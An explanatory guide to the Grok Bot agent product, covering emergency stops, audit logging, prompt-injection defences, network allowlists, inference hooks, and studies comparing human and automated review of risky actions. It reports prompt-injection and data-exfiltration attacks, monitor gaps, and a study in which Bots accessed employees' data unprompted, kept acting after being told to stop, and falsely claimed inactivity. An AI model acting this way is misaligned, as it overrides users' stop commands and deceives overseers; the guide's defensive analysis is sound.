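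The table compares the other options. The middle column follows the November documentation, and the last column includes some likely consequences that the makers don't state.

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deny an approval card | The proposed action, until the user's next message | Other work, including by other Bots |
| Take control of the screen | The Bot's work on that screen while the user completes a step | Other Bots, and possibly work that doesn't need the screen |
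| Pause a routine | Later runs | Other routines, and possibly a run that has already started |
| Sign out of a service | Use of that session | Work in other services, and a new sign-in with a saved login |
| Reset the computer | All work running on it | New work, because the Bots, saved files and logins return |
| Delete a Bot | That Bot and its routines | Other Bots, which can still use its files and sign-ins |
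| End a member's computer (Enterprise only) | All the Bots running on it | New work in the member's next session, and probably Cloud Agents, which use separate computers |

Taking control is a poor emergency stop because the makers designed it for steps a Bot can't complete, such as single sign-on. Reset stops more, but SpaceXSI presents it as a last resort for repairing the computer, and resetting can lose very recent changes. An individual who needs to stop everything might use Reset if "Stop now" has failed, and should then pause the routines before they start new work.

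Signing out protects a particular account even if the Bot keeps running. Many services let users end all their sessions from a security page, which they can open on their own laptop instead of the shared computer. To keep the Bots out, the user must also disconnect any app linked to that account and remove the account's login from Vault.

### Why ending a computer doesn't remove access

When an Enterprise administrator terminates a member's computer, Grok Bot shuts down the virtual machine but keeps its disk. The member still has a Grok Bot account, so their next session starts a new virtual machine with the same disk, including its files and possibly its website sign-ins. Terminating the computer doesn't affect the keys for connected apps, because they were never stored on it.

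The makers' advice on revoking a member's access has changed. In September, Cursor told companies that wanted "to revoke access quickly" to terminate the member's computer and revoke their sessions in the company's sign-in system. On 23 November, xAI wrote that terminating a computer "does not remove access." An administrator has to remove the member from the team or switch off Grok Bot for their group, and also end their sessions in the sign-in system. Emergency plans based on the September advice lack the step of removing the member or switching off Grok Bot.

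It should also find out who can end a computer. In September, only an organisation administrator could, because each member has one computer for all their teams. The security FAQ of 12 November also lists Enterprise team administrators, according to SpaceXSI, but xAI's guide of 23 November mentions only organisation administrators. Either way, ending the computer of someone on two teams interrupts the work of both.

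A self-serve team can't end a member's cloud computer or turn Grok Bot off, but its administrator can delete a member's Bot. As of 12 November, this includes personal Bots. On 31 October, Cursor described this power only for Bots that members had shared. Deletion is permanent and erases the Bot's conversation, which may be the best evidence of what went wrong. If there is time, the administrator should first ask the member to stop the Bot and save the relevant part of the chat.

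Grok Bot can also step in without a person. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference* says it has a detector for Bots that keep repeating the same message or request. This may help when a Bot is stuck, but a single mistake won't trigger it.

### Using the conversation as a record

For an individual, the conversation is the main record of a Bot's work. Grok Bot stores it outside the shared computer, so it survives a Reset. The user can search it for messages and files.

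The Bot's report is the least reliable part of this record. In the nightly sales routine, the Bot marked 12 people as "contacted" before any email had gone out, and its report could easily have repeated the mistake. xAI advises users to ask for evidence such as links, screenshots or a short action log. A screenshot of the saved page is better evidence than a log the Bot writes, because a model that misread a figure will probably repeat the error in its log.

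The owner could therefore add a standing instruction: "After changing a customer record, give me a link to it, the old value, the new value and a screenshot of the saved page." This gives small customers some of the detail that even the Enterprise logs leave out, but only if the Bot follows the instruction and somebody looks at the screenshots.

In August, the app kept a separate history of each routine's 20 most recent runs, according to xAI's *Work with Grok Bot*. That covers almost three weeks of a nightly routine but less than a day of an hourly one. If an hourly routine made a mistake at 14:00 on Tuesday, the record of that run would be gone by about 10:00 on Wednesday.

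An Enterprise administrator can also have Grok Bot delete all messages older than a set age, from 30 to 365 days. This setting is off by default. When it is on, Grok Bot doesn't notify anyone before deleting messages. SpaceXSI suggests hiding a Bot instead of deleting it if the user may need its work later.

### Audit logs and Action Recording

Enterprise customers have two further sources, which are easy to confuse. One is the audit log, which covers administration and security. As of 12 November, it included events such as someone creating a Bot, connecting an app or changing a routine, but not the work the Bot then did.

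Action Recording covers the work itself. It is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, Cursor keeps the records in an internal store for 90 days. They don't appear on the Audit Log page, so to receive them, the company has to set up an export to its own monitoring system in a common format called OpenTelemetry. According to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*, the export doesn't include anything from before it was set up. If a company sets it up only after an incident, it therefore won't receive the records of that incident this way, even if Action Recording was already on.

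The table lists the main events, as of 23 November.

| Event | What the record holds | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Typed command | The command with secrets removed, its result code and usually its duration | The command's output |
| Page visit | The site, the page's path and usually its title | Anything after a question mark in the address |
| Computer-use session | The number of clicks, typing actions, screenshots and so on, and the duration | The screenshots, the position of the clicks and the typed text |
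| Request to a connected app | The type of request, whether it succeeded, its duration and usually the app's name | What the Bot sent and received |
| Approval decision | Whether a person, Auto Review or another check decided, and the outcome | The card's text and the reviewer's reasons |
| File transfer | The direction, the outcome and the size of a completed transfer | The file's name, location and contents |
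| Message | The type of destination and whether the message went out | The recipient's name and the text |
| Routine run | What triggered it, how it ended and how long it took | The routine's name and instructions |

Other fields link actions that came from the same request and can show whether a user, another Bot or a routine started the work.

A log of everything that Bots read and typed would be a second copy of the company's private data, which the company would have to protect, so there is good reason to leave much of it out. But an investigator usually needs the missing details, such as the wrong figure that a Bot typed.

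The log also records little about approvals. If a person pressed Always allow, the entry is "allowed", the same as for a single approval, so the log doesn't show that the answer created a rule. The log leaves out the reviewer's reasons too, so a company can't learn from it why Auto Review let a harmful action through.

The records also differ in reliability. Cursor's servers directly record some events, including routine runs and requests to apps that Cursor contacts over the internet, and Cursor says that Bots "cannot" skip these records. Other events are reported by the Bot's computer, and Cursor calls those reports "best-effort". Bots have root access to that computer by default, so a missing report doesn't prove that nothing happened.

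### A wrong discount on Tuesday

A sales employee uses several Bots to keep a customer database up to date. On Wednesday, a colleague notices that one customer's discount is 40% when it should be 4%. The database's log lists the change under the employee's name at 14:05 on Tuesday. Because the Bots act as the employee, the log doesn't show whether a Bot or the employee typed the number.

A self-employed person with an individual plan can open each Bot's conversation and look for work around 14:05. They may find that the sales Bot was updating discounts from a spreadsheet then. If the spreadsheet has 4%, the Bot probably misread or mistyped it. If it has 40%, the Bot copied somebody else's mistake. If no Bot was working at 14:05, the person most likely made the change by hand.

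On a **self-serve team**, the employee can do the same, but the administrator can't. The administrator has the database log and a usage page that breaks down spending by product, but the usage page doesn't show what a Bot did at 14:05. The investigation therefore depends on the employee's help and on the conversation still existing. A network address in the database log may also help, unless the employee routes the Bots' traffic through their own desktop.

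An **Enterprise customer** with Action Recording off is in almost the same position. Its audit log might show that the employee changed a routine on Monday, which would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't show what the routine did on Tuesday.

If Action Recording and the export were both on before Tuesday, the administrator can find out much more without asking the employee. If the Bot used a connected app, the records could show that one Bot sent a successful request to update a customer at 14:05, that a routine had started the work, and that Auto Review had allowed it without asking a person. They wouldn't name the customer or include the 40%, so the administrator would have to match the times with the database log.

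The company can close this gap by also exporting the contents of app requests, which is off by default. The records then include up to 8 KiB (roughly 8,000 characters) of what the Bot sent and the same amount of what came back. This would probably be enough to show the Bot setting the discount to 40%. If the Bot had also read the spreadsheet through an app, the administrator might find the original 4%, although Cursor cuts long results short.

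If the Bot used the database's website instead, its activity records contain less detail. They might show a visit to the customer's page, then a four-minute session with 31 clicks and 12 typing actions. The page's path might contain the customer's number, but no setting adds the typed text to the activity records. A connected app is therefore the better choice for important records, even when the Bot could use the website equally well.

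If the database allows it, giving the Bot a separate account would be a cheaper way, on any plan, to tell whether the Bot or the employee made the change.

### Which model made the mistake

Users can't choose which AI model handles a request, and since at least 12 November they haven't been able to see which one did. Usage pages list the work only as Grok Bot usage, according to SpaceXSI.

Companies could see more in September, when Cursor's usage analytics identified the model that had served each request, even if another model had failed first. Grok Bot also followed a company's list of permitted models by default, although Cursor didn't guarantee that it would. By November, the list no longer applied to Grok Bot.

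The OpenTelemetry export has an optional field for a model's name. Cursor defines it as the model requested, which may not be the one that answered, and doesn't specify whether the field is filled in for Grok Bot. An Enterprise customer can check its own records, but they may not show which model answered.

Leaving the choice of model to Grok Bot spares users a decision that few could make well, and the makers can switch to a better model without asking anyone to change a setting. But hiding which model was chosen makes errors harder to trace. The obvious way to investigate the 40% discount is to give the Bot the same spreadsheet again. If it enters 4% this time, the employee can't tell whether a different model did the work or the same model read the figure correctly on the second attempt.

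If Bots in five departments of a larger company misread percentages in the same week, the company can't easily check whether one model was responsible, and it can't tell Grok Bot to avoid that model. The makers presumably know which model served each request, so it is worth sending them the time of the error. Meanwhile, the employee can test the task several times on made-up customers and check every result, since one correct run reveals little when a later run may use a different model.

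## Protecting a Bot from hostile web pages and messages

Someone outside the company can also try to cause a Bot to make mistakes. One method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page, email or file to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the Bot may already be signed in.

### A haiku nobody asked for

A harmless example comes from February 2025, when xAI's Grok 3 model answered questions on X and apparently searched other people's posts to do so. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reports that X user Fabian Stelzer discovered the problem. A post by someone outside the conversation could make Grok answer certain questions with a haiku praising an AI product, even though the people asking hadn't requested a poem.

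A language model receives the user's message, the page it just opened and the result of its last command as one long text. The surrounding program can label the parts, but the model still has to judge which sentences are instructions to follow. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* explains that models can't reliably distinguish a stranger's email from the user's own instructions. Developers therefore add guardrails against particular harmful actions, which the article compares to putting a barrier beside a dangerous bend instead of rebuilding the road.

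The confusion led Grok 3 to give a strange answer. Grok Bot turns some of its model's output into clicks, commands and messages, so the same confusion could lead it to send an email or change a customer's record.

### What a signed-in Bot reads

Many useful jobs involve reading what strangers write. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) describes connecting Grok Bot to the customer-support service Freshdesk through a work account. A Bot then checked for new support tickets every 15 minutes. McAteer reports no attack, but anyone who can open a ticket can submit text that the Bot will read.

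The design studio's sales Bot is in a similar position because it reads enquiries from people the owner has never met. It also shares a computer, and any active bank session, with the owner's other Bots. A hostile enquiry is dangerous if the Bot can also access private information and send it to someone. The Bot has much less to leak if it can't access private files, and it would struggle to pass on what it found if it couldn't send messages or open outside websites.

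Shared Bot templates can also contain text from strangers, including instructions the new user hasn't read. Gaurang's *Vet*, a user-made Bot, inspects templates for hidden instructions and rates them pass, warn or fail. This could help someone who would otherwise install a template unread. But Vet is also a model reading untrusted text, so a template might mislead it too, even though its description says it only reads.

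### Marking outside text as untrusted

According to xAI's security guide of 23 November 2026, Grok Bot marks outside content (web pages, results from connected apps and command output) as untrusted data before giving it to the model. The label is meant to make the model treat an instruction in an email, for example, as content rather than as an order. Nothing forces the model to do this, and xAI doesn't publish how often its models do.

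Labelling outside text as untrusted doesn't show whether the text is true. Even if the model always respects the label, a Bot that enters invoices still needs the amount and bank details from each one. A forged invoice can give the wrong bank details without containing any suspicious instruction, so the owner still has to compare new payment details with a source they already trust.

Auto Review adds a second judgment, made by a reviewer that counts only the user's own messages as requests, so an email can't authorise an action by asking for it. A narrow request also helps against attackers, because it makes unrelated actions easier to spot. If the user asks for a summary of today's enquiries and the Bot tries to send a client list to a stranger, the action clearly doesn't match the request. After a broader request such as "deal with today's enquiries", sending a file to someone who asked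 for it may look like part of the job.

Auto Review doesn't check memory, so a false "preference" saved from a hostile page could affect later work. In the unattended chats where Team Bots run without Auto Review by default, a Bot that reads customers' messages is protected only by its model's judgment and any limits on its accounts and network.

### Limiting where the computer can connect

A network limit still works if an attacker has fooled the model, because it blocks the connection whatever the Bot is trying to do. As of 23 November, an administrator could choose among four modes:

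| Mode | What the team's computers can reach |
|---|---|
| Allow All Network Access | Every destination |
| Allow All Sites Except These | Everything except the sites on a list |
| Defaults + Team Allowlist | Cursor's default destinations and the team's own list |
| Team Allowlist Only | The team's list and the destinations a computer needs to function |

Only the Enterprise plan includes these controls. Any team without a policy gets the first mode, which lets its Bots open any website that doesn't block them. Self-serve teams can't set a policy, so they stay in this mode, and Enterprise companies stay in it until an administrator chooses a network limit. Groups within a company can replace the team's policy with their own unless the administrator locks it.

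The third and fourth modes use an allowlist, which permits only the destinations it names. This suits a Bot with a predictable job. For example, a Bot that only processes invoices may need the accounting website and little else, so it has no reason to contact an attacker's newly registered site. An allowlist would make a Bot that researches new customers nearly useless, because that work requires access to much of the web.

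The second mode is much weaker. An administrator can block up to 50 sites across all groups' lists, and has to know about a malicious site before blocking it. xAI describes this blocking as "best effort, not a security boundary." It matches site names, so a request to a numerical internet address gets through, and some apps and encrypted connections can too. Search results can still list pages from a blocked site, though the Bot's browser will refuse to open them. The mode is reasonable for keeping Bots off a service the company doesn't want them to use, but not for stopping someone trying to get around it.

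Blocking sites can also interfere with ordinary work. Grok Bot has a tool that reads web pages without opening the browser, and while any site is blocked, the tool stops running the pages' scripts. Pages that depend on scripts can then come back empty.

### Closing both routes to a service

Blocking a connected app does not block the service's website. SpaceXAI explains in its security FAQ of 12 November that separate policies control the two, so a company that wants to keep its Bots off an online drive has to set both policies.

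An allowlist limits which websites the shared computer can open, but Cursor's servers contact most connected apps. The allowlist doesn't limit those apps unless an administrator also turns on "Apply to MCP servers" (MCP is the technical standard behind connected apps). This switch is off by default for every team. A company could choose the strictest mode and assume that its Bots can reach only ten services, when they can still use any app that the company's separate app policy permits. The blocklist covers apps even when the switch is off, so an administrator who moves from the blocklist to an allowlist could lose some protection without noticing.

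Data can also leak through permitted services. If Gmail is on the allowlist, a Bot can use it to email anyone. A network policy can't distinguish the studio's monthly newsletter from a client list being sent to a thief, so the owner also needs a way to check outgoing messages. Holding messages as drafts helps because a person sees the recipient and the text before they are sent.

Each user's files are on a separate virtual machine, which also limits the damage. A Bot that follows a hostile instruction shouldn't be able to open a colleague's files, but it can still write to the colleague.

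### Checking what the model reads

Enterprise customers can also screen text themselves with inference hooks, which were in beta in November. Before each request goes to a model, Cursor sends a copy to a security server that the company or its chosen supplier runs. The server allows or denies the request before the model sees it. For a web page, this works as follows:

1. The Bot opens the page, and Grok Bot adds its contents to the next request for the model.
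2. The company's server checks that request for hostile text, or for private data that shouldn't go to a model provider.
3. If the server allows the request, the model reads the page and chooses an action.
4. Auto Review and the network policy may still stop the action, but the hook doesn't check it as it happens.

If the server misses a hostile instruction in the second step, the hook won't catch the email the Bot sends in the fourth. The result of sending it may appear in the next request, so the server could detect the email then, but only after it has been sent. xAI therefore tells companies to keep Auto Review and the network policy in place.

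New hooks start in Shadow mode, which records what the security server would have denied without blocking anything. That is sensible for the first weeks, since a server that rejected every supplier's email would stop useful work. But the company has to remember to turn blocking on. It should also consider what the server stores, because the requests can contain customers' emails and other private text.

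Hooks let a company apply its own standards, but they work only as well as the server behind them. If that server uses a model to look for hostile text, the company is still relying on the judgment of a model, though a different one.

### The Trajectory Labs test

No published test appears to measure how often prompt injection succeeds against Grok Bot. The closest useful figures come from coding agents. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the evaluation. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude, but it didn't see the attack scenarios in advance.

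Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, for 720 attempts. A successful attempt would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as leaking private data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details. The table gives the results. In both Auto mode and Auto-review, a model checks actions before they run. Codex's Auto-review is OpenAI's feature, not the one in Cursor or Grok Bot.

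| Model and setting | Success rate | Successes in 720 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% | None |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | Less than one per model, on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% | 137 |

Codex's reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is a good reason to have one. The choice of model made an even bigger difference. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks bypassed, so the test can't measure how much protection auto mode added for them. Grok Bot's users can't choose the model that reads a hostile page, so they can't protect themselves by picking a more resistant one.

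The result of zero successful attacks is also less certain than 720 attempts suggest, because the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than runs of ten different scenarios, and a kind of attack the test left out might still succeed.

Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so none of the tested models faced attacks adjusted for it. Anthropic may have fixed some of the older model's weaknesses in its successors, which would improve Claude's results. Attacks designed for one Claude model might also work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Claude's results worse by comparison. An attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on a particular product, so real attack success rates could be higher for any of the tested models.

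The test used the same browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often when the agent worked through a browser than when it received results as text. If that also holds for Grok Bot, a connected app would be safer than a website for reading strangers' messages. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review, which could change the results.

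### Attacks on Grok's chat assistant

SpaceXAI's own models have had a more serious failure than the haiku. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported on 20 August that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, had made the Grok assistant send users' chats and other personal information to an outsider. SpaceXAI had known about the problem since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the report came out. The researchers believe that guardrails that scan incoming text failed to recognise the encrypted instructions. Inference hooks also check text before the model acts on it, so a company should test its server with disguised instructions before relying on it.

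This attack targeted the chat assistant, and SC Media gives no success rate. Grok Bot doesn't always use SpaceXSI's models, and it has defences the chat assistant may lack. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will recognise hostile text just because its maker has been warned about it.

### Two Israeli studies of Grok Bot

In November, three Israeli security companies published studies of Grok products. *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the news site ynet, covers all three. One study, by Claroc, found private data in apps that people had made with Grok Build, a separate product from Grok Bot (see also Dent, 2026, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*). The other two studies concern Grok Bot.

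Profero's study is the more worrying of the two for anyone whose Bot reads strangers' text. According to קאהאן, its researchers found that one malicious instruction could give an intruder full administrator control of the server the Bot worked on. The intruder could then copy the browser's cookies, take over connected services such as email and calendars, and keep a hidden way back in that didn't appear in the system's logs and survived a change of access keys. Walla's *סכנה* (2026) put the number of weaknesses at eight.

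Profero said the problem, which it had reported on 24 August, was still unfixed more than 75 days and 240 software updates later. The makers may have fixed it since, but customers were exposed for much of Grok Bot's first three months.

Profero's word "server" could mean the user's own virtual machine or the physical machine beneath it. All the reported damage is to one user's accounts, so the virtual machine seems more likely. In that case, the intruder got everything inside that virtual machine, but the separation between users held. If Profero meant the physical machine, other customers could have been at risk too.

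Keeping app tokens off the cloud computer may not be enough if an intruder can still use the connected apps from there. Someone who suspects a break-in should end their sessions and disconnect their apps from a different device. Reset could bring back whatever the intruder left on the computer. An intruder's hidden access is also a problem for Action Recording, which depends partly on reports from the same computer.

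The third study, by NewCore, looked at Grok Bot's automatic check-ins and didn't involve an attacker. Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Ars Technica article, describes what happened. Over five days, Bots belonging to two NewCore employees made 31 requests for data in the employees' calendars, email, Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code. Neither employee had asked for this. Some requests came late at night or while the laptop was closed. One employee told a Bot to stop four times, and it agreed but carried on. When asked later about one night, the Bot said it had been inactive.

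Reports differ on whether the Bots got the data. The headline of *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*, on the French site Developpez.com, says they did, while ynet describes attempts. The French article also blames Grok Bot's background checks, and Ubergizmo's headline calls the unapproved actions "by design". NewCore sells a gateway that controls what agents can reach, so it benefits if customers distrust the built-in controls. Two employees are also too few to show how common the behaviour is.

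The findings are still relevant to prompt injection. A Bot that checks the inbox unprompted also reads whatever strangers have sent. If one of those emails misled the Bot, its own account of what happened would be poor evidence, and the mail service's record of sent messages would be better.

### Separating the Bot that reads from the Bots that act

Suppose the studio's owner wants a Bot to sort enquiries from the public. The owner has no Enterprise plan, so network limits and inference hooks aren't available. The safest practical arrangement is to give that Bot no access to anything worth stealing.

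The owner could give the enquiry Bot its own Cursor user, which also gives it a separate computer. That user would have access to an inbox for enquiries but not to the bank, the accounts or the owner's main email. The Bot would record each person's name, the date and the kind of work they want, and leave any replies as drafts. If an enquiry tries to trick the Bot into sending the client list, the Bot can't send it because it has no access to the list. It could still leak other people's enquiries, so the owner should regularly move old ones out of the inbox.

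The handoff is the weak point, because if the owner's sales Bot later reads the full enquiries, the hostile text still reaches a Bot with access to everything. Passing on only a few short fields leaves much less room for hostile instructions, and the owner can read 12 short entries in a minute or two. The owner would then write the next request personally, such as "Draft a quote for entry 4, using our standard prices." The second user costs extra, and copying the entries takes time each morning. This is probably worth the money and time if the main account can reach client files or money, but not if it holds only a public events calendar.

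## Whether a person or a model judges risky actions better

Auto Review lets most of a Bot's actions run and asks the user about a few. The argument for this is that people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests, so a model should decide most of them and leave the person a small number to think about. Recent tests of coding agents and their supervisors strongly support the claim that people approve too much, but offer much less support for the idea that people judge well when they get fewer requests.

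### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests in a row. Gomes and McPeak gave it as a reason for building Cursor's reviewer. Drawing on experience at OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent requests make people less safe, because some users switch to a mode without checks and others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its restricted area, even though a Python program can do almost anything.

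In August 2026, Anthropic reported similar habits among users of Claude Code. About 62% of them had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A few involved both problems.

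Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it checks. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting a job, which is better evidence of how closely they pay attention. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference, but people do push back when a decision seems worth reading.

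In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read every request called doing so "exhausting".

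### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also compared people with a model directly. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then tested auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, on the same commands.

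The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

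Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone, so there is little sign here that people notice different things from a model. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. This suggests that the commands that got past the model were harder for people too, although six cases are too few to be sure.

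The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore explains part of the gap, but not most of it. If asking less often helped only by keeping people fresh, they would still block only about 17%, far below auto mode's 89%.

### When the reviewer asks instead of blocking

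In Anthropic's test, auto mode stopped the commands by itself. Grok Bot's reviewer can instead leave the decision to the user, so a dangerous action can get through in two ways. The reviewer may miss it, in which case no approval card appears unless an Ask first rule or a fixed stop applies. The reviewer may also catch it, but the user may press Allow.

Yan (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the tasks.

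One group had to approve all 18 actions, and blocked the seven that went too far 59.6% of the time. For a second group, a model let eight actions run and flagged the other ten for approval, including all seven that went too far. People in this group approved 142 of the 308 requests about those seven actions and blocked the other 53.9%. Cutting the requests from 18 to ten therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful. However, the sessions were short, and the first group may not have had time to get tired.

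Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group with the model, 84% agreed to a phone call to confirm the flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only 30% agreed to the public post. The participants also had no real money or privacy at stake, so people may be more careful with their own accounts.

The next table applies different refusal rates to the 1,053 commands from Anthropic's test. The figures are for a hypothetical reviewer that is as good as auto mode and turns every command it catches into an approval card. Grok Bot's reviewer may do better or worse, so the figures are an illustration, not an estimate.

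| Share of the 937 cards that users deny | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 937 (89%) | 116 |
| 90% | 843 (80%) | 210 |
| 54%, as in Yan's second group | 505 (48%) | 548 |
| 15%, as in Anthropic's test | 137 (13%) | 916 |

In the last row, a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands ends up stopping slightly fewer than the testers did alone. Asking still has an advantage over blocking, because a user who knows an action is fine can approve it with one click. But the reviewer's accuracy protects only users who take the card seriously.

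Yan's third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan's data don't show why this group approved more than the others, and each person saw only the actions their own rules had flagged. "Never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. Grok Bot's personal rules have no "never" option, so an Ask first rule guarantees only a chance to refuse. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, which suggests that feeling in control doesn't reliably indicate how well protected a person is.

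### Limits of Anthropic's test

Anthropic sells the product that performed best in its test. It doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. If they saw only a handful, the results tell us less about the model than the total of 1,053 testers suggests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted.

Anthropic answered this last objection with data from real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't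 explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These people had something to lose, so the result usefully adds to the experiment. But the users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. Both percentages describe flagged sessions, so they aren't the rates of harm in ordinary use.

Outside testing partly addresses the concern about a company evaluating its own product. During a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve auto mode, mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the updated version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those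 that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That combined rate includes attacks Anthropic had already seen, so it may understate the miss rate on new ones.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that the pilot left open, such as what it means for a user to authorise an action and when a reviewer should step in. The pilot had no human comparison, so it is evidence that the reviewer is fairly good but not that people are worse.

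A reviewer could catch every dangerous action by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same product, gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic warned that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of critical systems, and in August it still advised people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

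The biggest difference from Grok Bot is probably the kind of decision. A shell command can be hard to read even for a programmer. A request to send a price list to a named client is much easier to understand, and the owner of a design studio knows whether that client should have it. People in Yan's study, who saw actions described in everyday language, blocked more than half of the excessive ones. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic's 13.6%, but office workers may not miss as many as six dangerous actions in seven.

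Grok Bot's approval cards will probably appear less often than Claude Code's manual prompts, and some carry a warning such as "This can't be undone". Among those who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete data or to gain extra privileges. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. Their results suggest that warnings work best when they interrupt the person and are easy to check. An approval card interrupts the work, but checking it may mean opening the live preview or another service, which a busy user may not do. No published study has measured how well people answer Grok Bot's cards.

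### What the user knows and the model doesn't

A reviewer may make the wrong decision because the user never stated a limit. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on requests to cancel jobs, restart services and delete old files and branches. They deliberately left some of the requests' limits unclear. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from an experiment without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague.

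| Reviewer | Actions beyond the allowed scope that it approved | Proper actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These results look far worse than the companies' own. Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. The products and models had changed between the tests, but differences in the requests probably explain more of the gap. In 132 of the 143 cases that Yang and colleagues counted as out of scope, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer can't apply a rule it hasn't been given, and switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

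The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and resubmitted the same actions. The reviewers now approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions, depending on the product, and blocked fewer proper ones. When the agents repeated the whole jobs with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. The added sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were more complete than what users would usually write. The result still supports xAI's advice to put a boundary in the request.

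Some mistakes remained even when the limits were stated. In one such run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations generally mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Such an action can still be wrong, for example if a studio sends a customer the wrong discount.

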